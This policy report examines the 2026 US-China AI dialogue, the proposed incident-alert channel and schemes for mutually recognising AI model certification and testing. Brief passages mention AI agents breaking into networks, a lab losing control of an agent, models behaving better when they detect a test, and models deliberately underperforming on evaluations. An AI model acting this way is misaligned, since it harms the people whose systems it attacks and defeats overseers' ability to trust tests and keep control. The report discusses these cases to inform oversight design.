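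Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials in both countries had grown more worried since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities (Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026)). But by July the governments had announced few details of the dialogue.

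On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and might resume in about two months. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though Bessent did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

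China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the dialogue was part of their regular economic and trade consultations, alongside talks on tariffs. In the 2024 talks, China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and the White House and the State Department led the American side.

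Xi then visited Washington. On the morning of their summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and called for AI to stay under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy, because Bessent had just proposed a formal channel with China.

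### The two official texts

The White House published the US account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday. China's State Council, its central government, used the same wording as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, compares that wording with the American version.

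| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |

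The differences are small. The Chinese text does not use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American deadline would also have allowed a meeting in October.

Neither government promised to give the other access to a company or a model, allow any inspection, share test results, or send information at regular intervals. The texts set no deadline for a warning and do not mention AI companies.

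Other parts of the Chinese document describe closer cooperation. It reports that police and anti-drug agencies from the two countries have jointly solved several cases and caught dozens of suspects. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the document does not specify which would apply if an AI agent disrupted a military network.

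The Associated Press called the Chinese statement "light on details" in a report that ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was quoted in the same report and was more positive. Wang thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable by basing it on more than the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

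### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who had studied China's algorithm registry, had hoped the November round would turn the talks into a regular dialogue. He also wanted it to give the two sides a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

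Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks. Trump called for more cooperation in several areas, including "super intelligence".

The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first commitment but not the second. The Chinese account includes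 only Xi's general statement that AI must always remain under human control.

Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a November round of the AI dialogue or say that the incident channel is working, though officials could have met without announcing it. For the trade talks, by contrast, China's commerce ministry gave 13 November as the date of the first meeting of the Board of Trade, a new body for tariff cuts (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

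### Exchanging methods for testing models

In his November speech, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts don't mention this exchange, and China has not confirmed it in the Shenzhen account.

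American officials could share testing practices with China without revealing how any model scored. For example, they could explain how testers seal a model off from the internet, or how they check whether it behaves better when it recognizes a test. Sheehan suggested both subjects at a Brookings event in October and argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits.

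The United States could still learn something about Chinese oversight this way. China's published standard does not require testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If Chinese experts described how they test for this, the Americans would at least know that someone in China does. The two countries would also have to agree on test methods before they could agree to recognize each other's results.

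But companies hold much of the practical knowledge, and Lim and Kok point out that the plan leaves them out. Including them would be awkward. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Some test methods are also sensitive, because a technique that draws out a model's strongest hacking skills is useful to anyone who wants to use them.

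At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject for talks.

### Four gaps in the plan

Suppose the Shanghai company's coding agent had broken into an online shop in Ohio instead of Brazil and copied its customers' records. The September agreement leaves it unclear whether Beijing would tell anyone in Washington.

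**What counts as an incident.** Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security and in November of "serious incidents". The official texts refer only to AI or SI incidents. The theft in Ohio is certainly an AI incident and perhaps a serious one, but it hardly threatens national security.

A real case from July 2026 is just as hard to classify. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The American government could have called this a domestic matter, since an American company's agents had attacked a platform based in the United States. Chinese developers who publish their models on Hugging Face might have disagreed.

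Neither text names an agency or official to run either end of the channel, which some commentators have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent and He Lifeng, who have led the talks so far, are both responsible for economic policy. The CAC and MIIT receive China's domestic reports of incidents and software flaws. According to Geopolitechs, they supported the earlier AI dialogue but did not lead it. If the commerce ministry ran the Chinese end, the CAC would first have to tell the ministry about the theft.

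Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have been unreliable. Lim and Kok write that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Chinese operators must report serious incidents to their own authorities within hours, so Chinese officials could know about some incidents the same day. How quickly Washington heard would then depend on how long Beijing took to decide what to tell it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send "prompt warnings" about its own models, a phrase that sets no deadline.

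After a warning, American investigators would want the agent's activity logs to see whether a person had ordered the theft. The company would still need the Chinese authorities' approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law to share them, so the decision would be political.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes a fuller arrangement. The two governments would agree on definitions of AI incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident together afterwards. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly proposes named points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. The two governments could adopt all these measures without letting inspectors into laboratories.

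### Why the design suits China

The Chinese government would decide what to send through the channel, when, and in how much detail. The company would not speak to a foreign authority, so it would not have to work out whether Article 36 applied. No foreign official would enter a Chinese laboratory. This arrangement is close to the voluntary transparency that China prefers on nuclear weapons.

Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities" and does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made a related case for "selective sharing", in which the governments could begin with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and share more over time. Chan considered even limited official talks important because Chinese participants need approval from the top.

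Both governments have an interest in preventing an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Sun works, warns that when major powers distrust each other, one could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory got into an American power company's network, American officials would see an intrusion from China and might suspect the Chinese military. Beijing could call within the hour to explain that the laboratory had lost control of the agent and was shutting it down.

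A government that had ordered the attack could tell the same story. The call would be more convincing if it included facts the Americans could check, such as which accounts the agent was using and when it would stop. The channel is therefore most useful for incidents the receiving government can already see, because that government can compare the warning with its own evidence.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists is also a promising subject. Another text from Tsinghua CISS calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. A government that warns of a criminal group using an AI model admits no fault, so it has less reason to withhold the information.

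### How little silence reveals

A foreign government cannot learn much from a channel that carries no warnings. Suppose American analysts see a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident at a Chinese laboratory in any given month, and a month passes without a warning. How far they should lower their estimate for that month depends on how likely China is to report such an incident.

| Share of serious incidents that China reports | Chance that an incident occurred in a silent month |
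|---|---|
| All | 0 per cent |
| 9 in 10 | About 1 per cent |
| 3 in 10 | About 7 per cent |
| None | 10 per cent |

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a real problem. If China reported three in ten incidents, a month without reports would barely change the analysts' estimate. The analysts also would not know what share China actually reported, so they could not tell which row of the table applied.

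The warnings that did arrive would not be representative of all incidents. A government has most reason to report incidents that the other side will discover anyway, or that it can blame on someone else, and least reason to report an agent that escaped its restrictions during an internal test and did no damage outside. Yet a foreign safety regulator might learn more about the risks of the next model from that report than from news of a theft. American officials would have the same choice about incidents at American laboratories, so China would face the same uncertainty.

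Neither September text attaches any consequence to withholding a warning. By contrast, China opened its audit files when its companies risked losing access to American stock exchanges. Chinese officials could also reasonably fear that reporting a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model would help to justify more US restrictions. When Treasury Secretary Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in an interview, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and called America's technological lead the best defence. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

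One American argument for the dialogue could add to that fear. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, soon after the two countries agreed on end-use visits. In July Chu said that the United States learns where China is going with AI, including its "successes and failures", by talking to Chinese officials. Chu argued that without the talks the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

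Analysts outside the two governments tend to support the channel without expecting much from it at first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought it was an easily achievable way to build confidence, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. Harjani also expected it to have little effect on their competition. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, said the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Chen thought later meetings could turn to harder subjects, such as the use of AI in weapons.

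Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different sequence of steps to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted countries to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with alerts. Verification would make a government's silence better evidence that no incident had occurred, because a government that hid one would risk being caught.

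An easier improvement would be for each side to send a message every month, even when it had nothing to report. Falsely reporting "no serious incidents" would be riskier for a government than not calling, because the lie might later come out. The two governments would first have to agree on what a serious incident is.

The channel is also bilateral. If the Shanghai agent had broken into the Brazilian shop, neither September text would require China to tell Brazil, or require the United States to pass on a warning it had received.

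## Proposals to recognise each other's AI oversight

A foreign government that relies on an incident channel learns about a model after something has gone wrong. If it recognised the home regulator's work, it could learn about the model before its own citizens start using it. There are three main designs: an international body could certify whole countries, governments could accept each other's test results, or existing accreditation networks could vouch for the people who do the testing.

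### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to their own regulators. They modelled it on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. The scheme would leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. It would work roughly as follows:

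1. Governments agree on minimum standards for models that could endanger public safety.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator. In one version, the regulator licenses large training runs, the companies that do them and the data centres they use.
3. A developer tells its own regulator about the data, hardware and training method before it builds a model. The developer or an outside tester then assesses the risks.
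4. The international body checks that the state has adopted the standards and is able to enforce them.
5. Other states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

The agreement could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an international agreement, since each would rather leave the cost to others. This rule would make enforcement the default, and a government would have to make a political effort to avoid it.

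Brazil would learn very little about any particular Chinese model from such a scheme. It would know that outside examiners had judged China's rules adequate and its regulators able to enforce them, but the developer's documents and test results would stay in China. The US Federal Aviation Administration already runs a similar programme. It assesses whether a foreign country's aviation authority meets international standards, without examining individual airlines, and can bar that country's airlines if the authority falls short.

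The design would appeal to Beijing because no foreign inspector would enter a Chinese laboratory. Beijing would find the import bans harder to accept. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might have to start the scheme, and if the United States and its allies did so without China, it would look like the rule-making by blocs that China condemned in its 2025 white paper. They also concede that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation, and suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology.

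A ban would also be hard to enforce at the border. A Brazilian company can download a Chinese model's weights in an afternoon, so the ban would have to cover every product the company builds with them.

### Accepting test results

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, suggests a more gradual approach. The conference is a Beijing-based organization that grew out of an annual event hosted by the CAC. Contributors to the document include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. One of its three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also co-wrote the proposal to certify countries. The document states that it does not represent any country's position, so it is not evidence of Chinese policy, but it does show that people close to Chinese industry are willing to support the idea publicly.

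It gives recognition a single line. Governments should begin by exchanging methods and testing models together, and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Its other suggestions show what would have to come first:

- a shared protocol for classifying risks, setting test conditions and presenting results;
- joint test tasks and data sets, and joint "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
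- records of who tested the model, what they covered, which risks remain and when to look again;
- new tests after major updates.

Retesting would fill a gap in the Chinese filing system, where few companies refile when they change a model. The document also asks testers to separate a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. For an open-weight model, a foreign government would mostly want to know about the abilities, because users can remove the safeguards.

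This design would give a foreign state more information about a model than the other two. Brazil might see, for example, that a particular version completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks in a Chinese laboratory's test, and could decide for itself whether that was too many. Brazil would not learn about dangers the test left out, or whether the laboratory had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

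Government institutes from several countries already test AI together, though without China. They formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which tested AI agents in 2025 and published points of agreement on automated testing in February 2026. China was not among the network's ten founding members.

The World Internet Conference also surveyed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public documents up to 31 August 2026. One of the survey's 22 indicators combines recognition of certificates, cross-border disputes and enforcement against foreign companies. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, so at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" for these.

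Even that figure overstates how much recognition exists. A country can reach the second-highest grade, which counts as stable, without recognizing any foreign certificate. It needs joint investigations with other countries, a ruling against a foreign AI provider, and either a channel for cross-border disputes or rules on foreign services' access to its market. Italy's order against DeepSeek would count as such a ruling, although Italy issued it after failing to get information. Other results suggest that many countries have little oversight to recognize. Fewer than 40 per cent had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. The survey does not rank countries, and it includes a caveat that a lack of public evidence does not prove that an arrangement is missing.

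### Accrediting the testers

A government that relies on a foreign test has to trust the laboratory that ran it. For many ordinary products, accreditation provides that trust. A national accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent. Accreditation bodies in different countries check each other through two networks, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, which have been merging. Accreditation bodies from China, the United States and Brazil take part.

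If a laboratory in Shenzhen wanted to test whether models help beginners write malicious software, China's accreditation body would examine the laboratory's staff, methods and independence, and foreign assessors would periodically examine the accreditation body. Brazil could then treat the laboratory's report on a model as the work of competent testers. Brazil would see the report only if someone shared it, and could still reject it because these arrangements commit the accreditation bodies, not the governments.

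Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows a testing body from outside the EU to assess products for the European market if its country has an agreement with the EU. But the article covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not general-purpose models.

Accreditors also need a standard to check against, and there is no agreed standard for dangerous capabilities. Certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work, but a company could follow every procedure in it and still release a dangerous model. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) identifies two common ways for certification to fail. Companies may display the certificate without really doing what it stands for, or the scheme may not achieve its goals. A management certificate held by the developer of a dangerous model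 could be an example of either.

| | Certified countries | Accepted test results | Accredited testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information? | The international body; other states see its verdict | The foreign government | Anyone to whom the company or laboratory sends the report |
| What does it cover? | A state's rules and its ability to enforce them | One version of a model, on agreed tests | The tester's competence, and the result if shared |
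| Who can check it? | The international body's auditors | Foreign testers, if they can repeat the test | Assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies |
| What happens if someone withholds it? | Loss of certification and access to markets | The foreign state refuses recognition | The tester can lose its accreditation |

### What each side could offer

Any exchange would have to start with the information regulators already collect. China's filing requirements have little in common with the American and European rules on frontier models, most of which are very new.

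| Source of oversight | What the authorities get | Does it address frontier risks? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filings | Documents and test accounts before launch | Hardly, in the published standard | New guidance on AI agents since May and rules on human-like services since July |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
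| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Amended; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US federal testing | Results of the government's own tests | Yes | Voluntary for companies; work on standards for AI agents began in February |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Safety plans, a report on each model, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Yes | Voluntary, but the AI Office has been able to enforce the law behind it since August |

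The federal testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The EU code, which is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, gives companies that sign it a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it.

The two sides have complementary strengths. Chinese officials can test a model before the public uses it, but the published standard focuses mainly on content. The American states and the EU ask about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but rely heavily on companies' own tests. CAISI tests for dangerous capabilities itself, though it needs a company's consent to examine a model that isn't public. If China and California exchanged the information they have now, each would learn about risks other than the ones it asks companies about.

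It's also unclear who would sign for the United States. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their lesser agreements with foreign powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the federal government might not want to present those laws abroad as American oversight. California's act lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign ones. The act does allow a limited form of equivalence, in which a company can satisfy the state's reporting rule by following a federal rule that California has designated as strict enough.

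The thresholds also differ. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Trager and colleagues offered 10^24 as an example of a licensing threshold, and V3 would have needed a licence at that level. It falls below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk and far below the 10^26 at which California's law begins. China's filing requirement does not depend on the amount of computation, and DeepSeek had to file because it offered a chatbot to the public.

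*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of these smaller AI powers address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. Governments deciding whether their rules are equivalent would therefore often be comparing rules that apply to different models.

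### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on what the United States and China might agree to test. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and companies' technical papers, and read them in the original languages. They went through these line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

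| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

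The two countries agree more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. For example, both worry that users know too little, but they overlap only weakly on requiring companies to disclose information. Recognising each other's oversight depends on tests and audits, which are in the middle row of the table.

China and the United States both wanted standardized testing, but they approached chemical and biological dangers differently. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". The American documents focused on how much more a model helps someone make a weapon than the internet already does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss nerve agents and still fail the American one if its refusals were easy to get around.

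American documents treated independent audits as desirable in their own right, whereas Chinese documents presented them as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

The study is already dated because its American evidence relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers left out state laws, so the results do not reflect California's or New York's. They also did not formally measure how consistently different people sorted the passages. Similar wording doesn't mean that two governments enforce their rules the same way.

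The study recommends limiting talks on technical standards to commercial product safety, such as reliability and robustness, and leaving national security risks to a separate government dialogue. That may well be the easiest place to start, but the first certificates would then cover the risks that least worry foreign security officials.

### How much a certificate is worth

A certificate is useful to a foreign state only if unsafe models are much less likely than safe ones to get it. That value can disappear quickly. In an invented example, 200 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and the home regulator certifies 760 of the 800 safe ones, or 95 per cent.

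| What the regulator does | Unsafe models that pass | Certified models, safe and unsafe | Chance that a certified model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the danger and acts on the result | 20 of 200 (10%) | 780 | 2.6% |
| Runs the same test but waives half the failures | 110 of 200 (55%) | 870 | 12.6% |
| Does not test for the danger | 180 of 200 (90%) | 940 | 19.1% |

The last column divides the number of unsafe models that pass by the number of all models that pass. As a formula, this is

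chance unsafe = (u × f) ÷ (u × f + (1 − u) × s)

where *u* is the share of all models that are unsafe, *f* the share of unsafe models that pass, and *s* the share of safe models that pass. In the top row this is 0.2 × 0.1 divided by (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 0.02 ÷ 0.78.

If the test is honest and relevant, a certificate cuts the estimated risk that a model is unsafe from 20 per cent to less than 3 per cent. If the regulator does not test for the danger, the estimate falls only to 19.1 per cent. It falls at all only because the example assumes that unsafe models still pass slightly less often, perhaps because careless companies also fail other checks. If they passed as often as safe models, the certificate would not change the estimate.

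Waivers are especially problematic because outsiders can't see them. The regulator in the middle row uses the same test as the one above it and could publish the same description of its methods, but the models it certifies are about five times as likely to be unsafe.

The example is simplified, because real models are not just safe or unsafe, and one failure could matter more than a hundred others. A regulator might waive failures mainly for its largest companies, whose models reach the most people. The calculation also leaves out changes to a model after certification. Most importantly, a foreign government would not know any of the three numbers. The share of unsafe models that pass is the most important of the three, and also the one the home regulator has the most reason to hide.

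### The case for recognition

A home regulator can see things that foreigners can't. The CAC tests a chatbot before launch, while a foreign tester usually has to wait until release. The regulator can also obtain internal records that Article 36 of the Data Security Law would stop a company from giving to a foreign authority.

Without foreign certificates, many countries would realistically have no tests at all. Trager and colleagues point out that every state struggles to regulate a technology as complex as AI and would gain by pooling expertise. Even an imperfect certificate can help a government that has no testers of its own, if the government knows what the certificate covers.

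Recognition could also improve the oversight it relies on. If several large markets accepted Chinese certificates only when they included tests for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to ask for those tests. The CAC or another Chinese body would then have a reason to develop them. This would work less well on developers that only publish their model weights.

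### Objections and replies

Critics can object that China and Europe test for different things, so a Chinese certificate would not show whether a model meets European requirements. This is a convincing argument against declaring the two systems equivalent today, but a weaker one against accepting the results of one narrow test. A Chinese laboratory could run a cyberattack test that both governments had agreed on, whatever the CAC required for its own filings, just as China's aviation authority tests seat belts against the American standard.

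National interest is harder to deal with, because a regulator may go easy on a leading company and governments may weaken their rules to help their own industry compete. The usual reply is that a dangerous model threatens people at home as well. Trager and colleagues note that the major powers share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from small groups that might threaten them. That should make regulators fairly reliable on biological weapons, but less so on a model that is good at breaking into foreign computer networks, which its own government might regard as an advantage. Outside audits and the threat of losing market access would help but would not remove the conflict of interest.

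Most of these arrangements would not cover secret models. China's filing rules exempt systems that a company uses only internally, and the proposal to certify countries excludes military AI. A state could therefore present certificates for its public chatbots while its most powerful model remained unreleased. Supporters can answer that certificates would still cover the products that foreigners use. California now requires large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. Licensing large training runs before they start would go further, but none of these measures would expose a project that a government had decided to hide.

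*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how outsiders might detect such a project. Other countries might notice the effects if the state used the model widely in its economy. But the state could use it for AI research or cyber operations, which are easy to conceal.

The last major objection is that sharing findings could leak secrets. A rival could learn what a model can do from its score on a hacking test, and the method that produced the score may be dangerous too. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues reply that their international body would examine regulators, so most company secrets would stay with the home government. They accept that the standards themselves would still carry some risk, because writing a good test can require detailed knowledge of how the best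 models work.

The two governments could share only whether a model passed or failed a test against an agreed limit. This would protect the details but hide how close the model came to failing. It would also leave foreign experts little to check, so their government would have to take the result largely on trust.

### Ways to check a certificate

Joint tests would let foreign experts judge the home regulator's competence directly. They could start with a model whose weights are already public, so that neither side had to reveal an unreleased product. The teams would test the same version separately and then compare results. A large difference would show that the method was unclear or that one team had missed something. But the home team would know foreigners were watching, so good work on a joint test would not rule out waivers later.

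Spot checks are better at catching waivers. Suppose Brazil picked 30 certified models at random and tested them perfectly. If the home regulator were the honest one in the example, Brazil would have about a 46 per cent chance of finding no unsafe models. If the regulator waived half the failures, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. A clean result would therefore be strong evidence against widespread waivers, but real tests are imperfect, and a sample of 30 could easily miss favours for one or two large companies.

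A foreign government can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek models and published its test results in September 2025. For closed models, the home state would have to agree to the checks and let the foreign government choose the sample. American audit inspectors insisted on choosing which files they reviewed in China.

Technical verification could show that the model on sale is the one that passed the test. Scher and Thiergart describe how this might work with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden. During the test, the chip computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the model's weights and code. It computes another when the company offers the model to the public. If the company has swapped or retrained the model, the two hashes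 will not match.

In 2024 they estimated that this was one to four years away, and were unsure whether existing chips could resist a determined government. Open-weight models allow a much simpler version. The regulator could print the hash of the tested weights on the certificate, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the file they had downloaded. This would show whether officials have seen the version that foreigners are using, which China's public lists do not.

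A matching fingerprint does not show that the test was good. Scher and Thiergart warn that testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and that a developer or the model itself might deliberately underperform.

More ambitious hardware could monitor training as well as testing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 possible mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Meters built into chips to count their operations, for example, might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that such devices need not be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

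China would have its own reason to distrust controls built into chips. As Ansari notes, they give power to the few countries that produce the chips, a group the United States currently dominates. A Chinese official asked to accept an American-designed chip as a neutral source of evidence might reasonably wonder whether it was also reporting other information.
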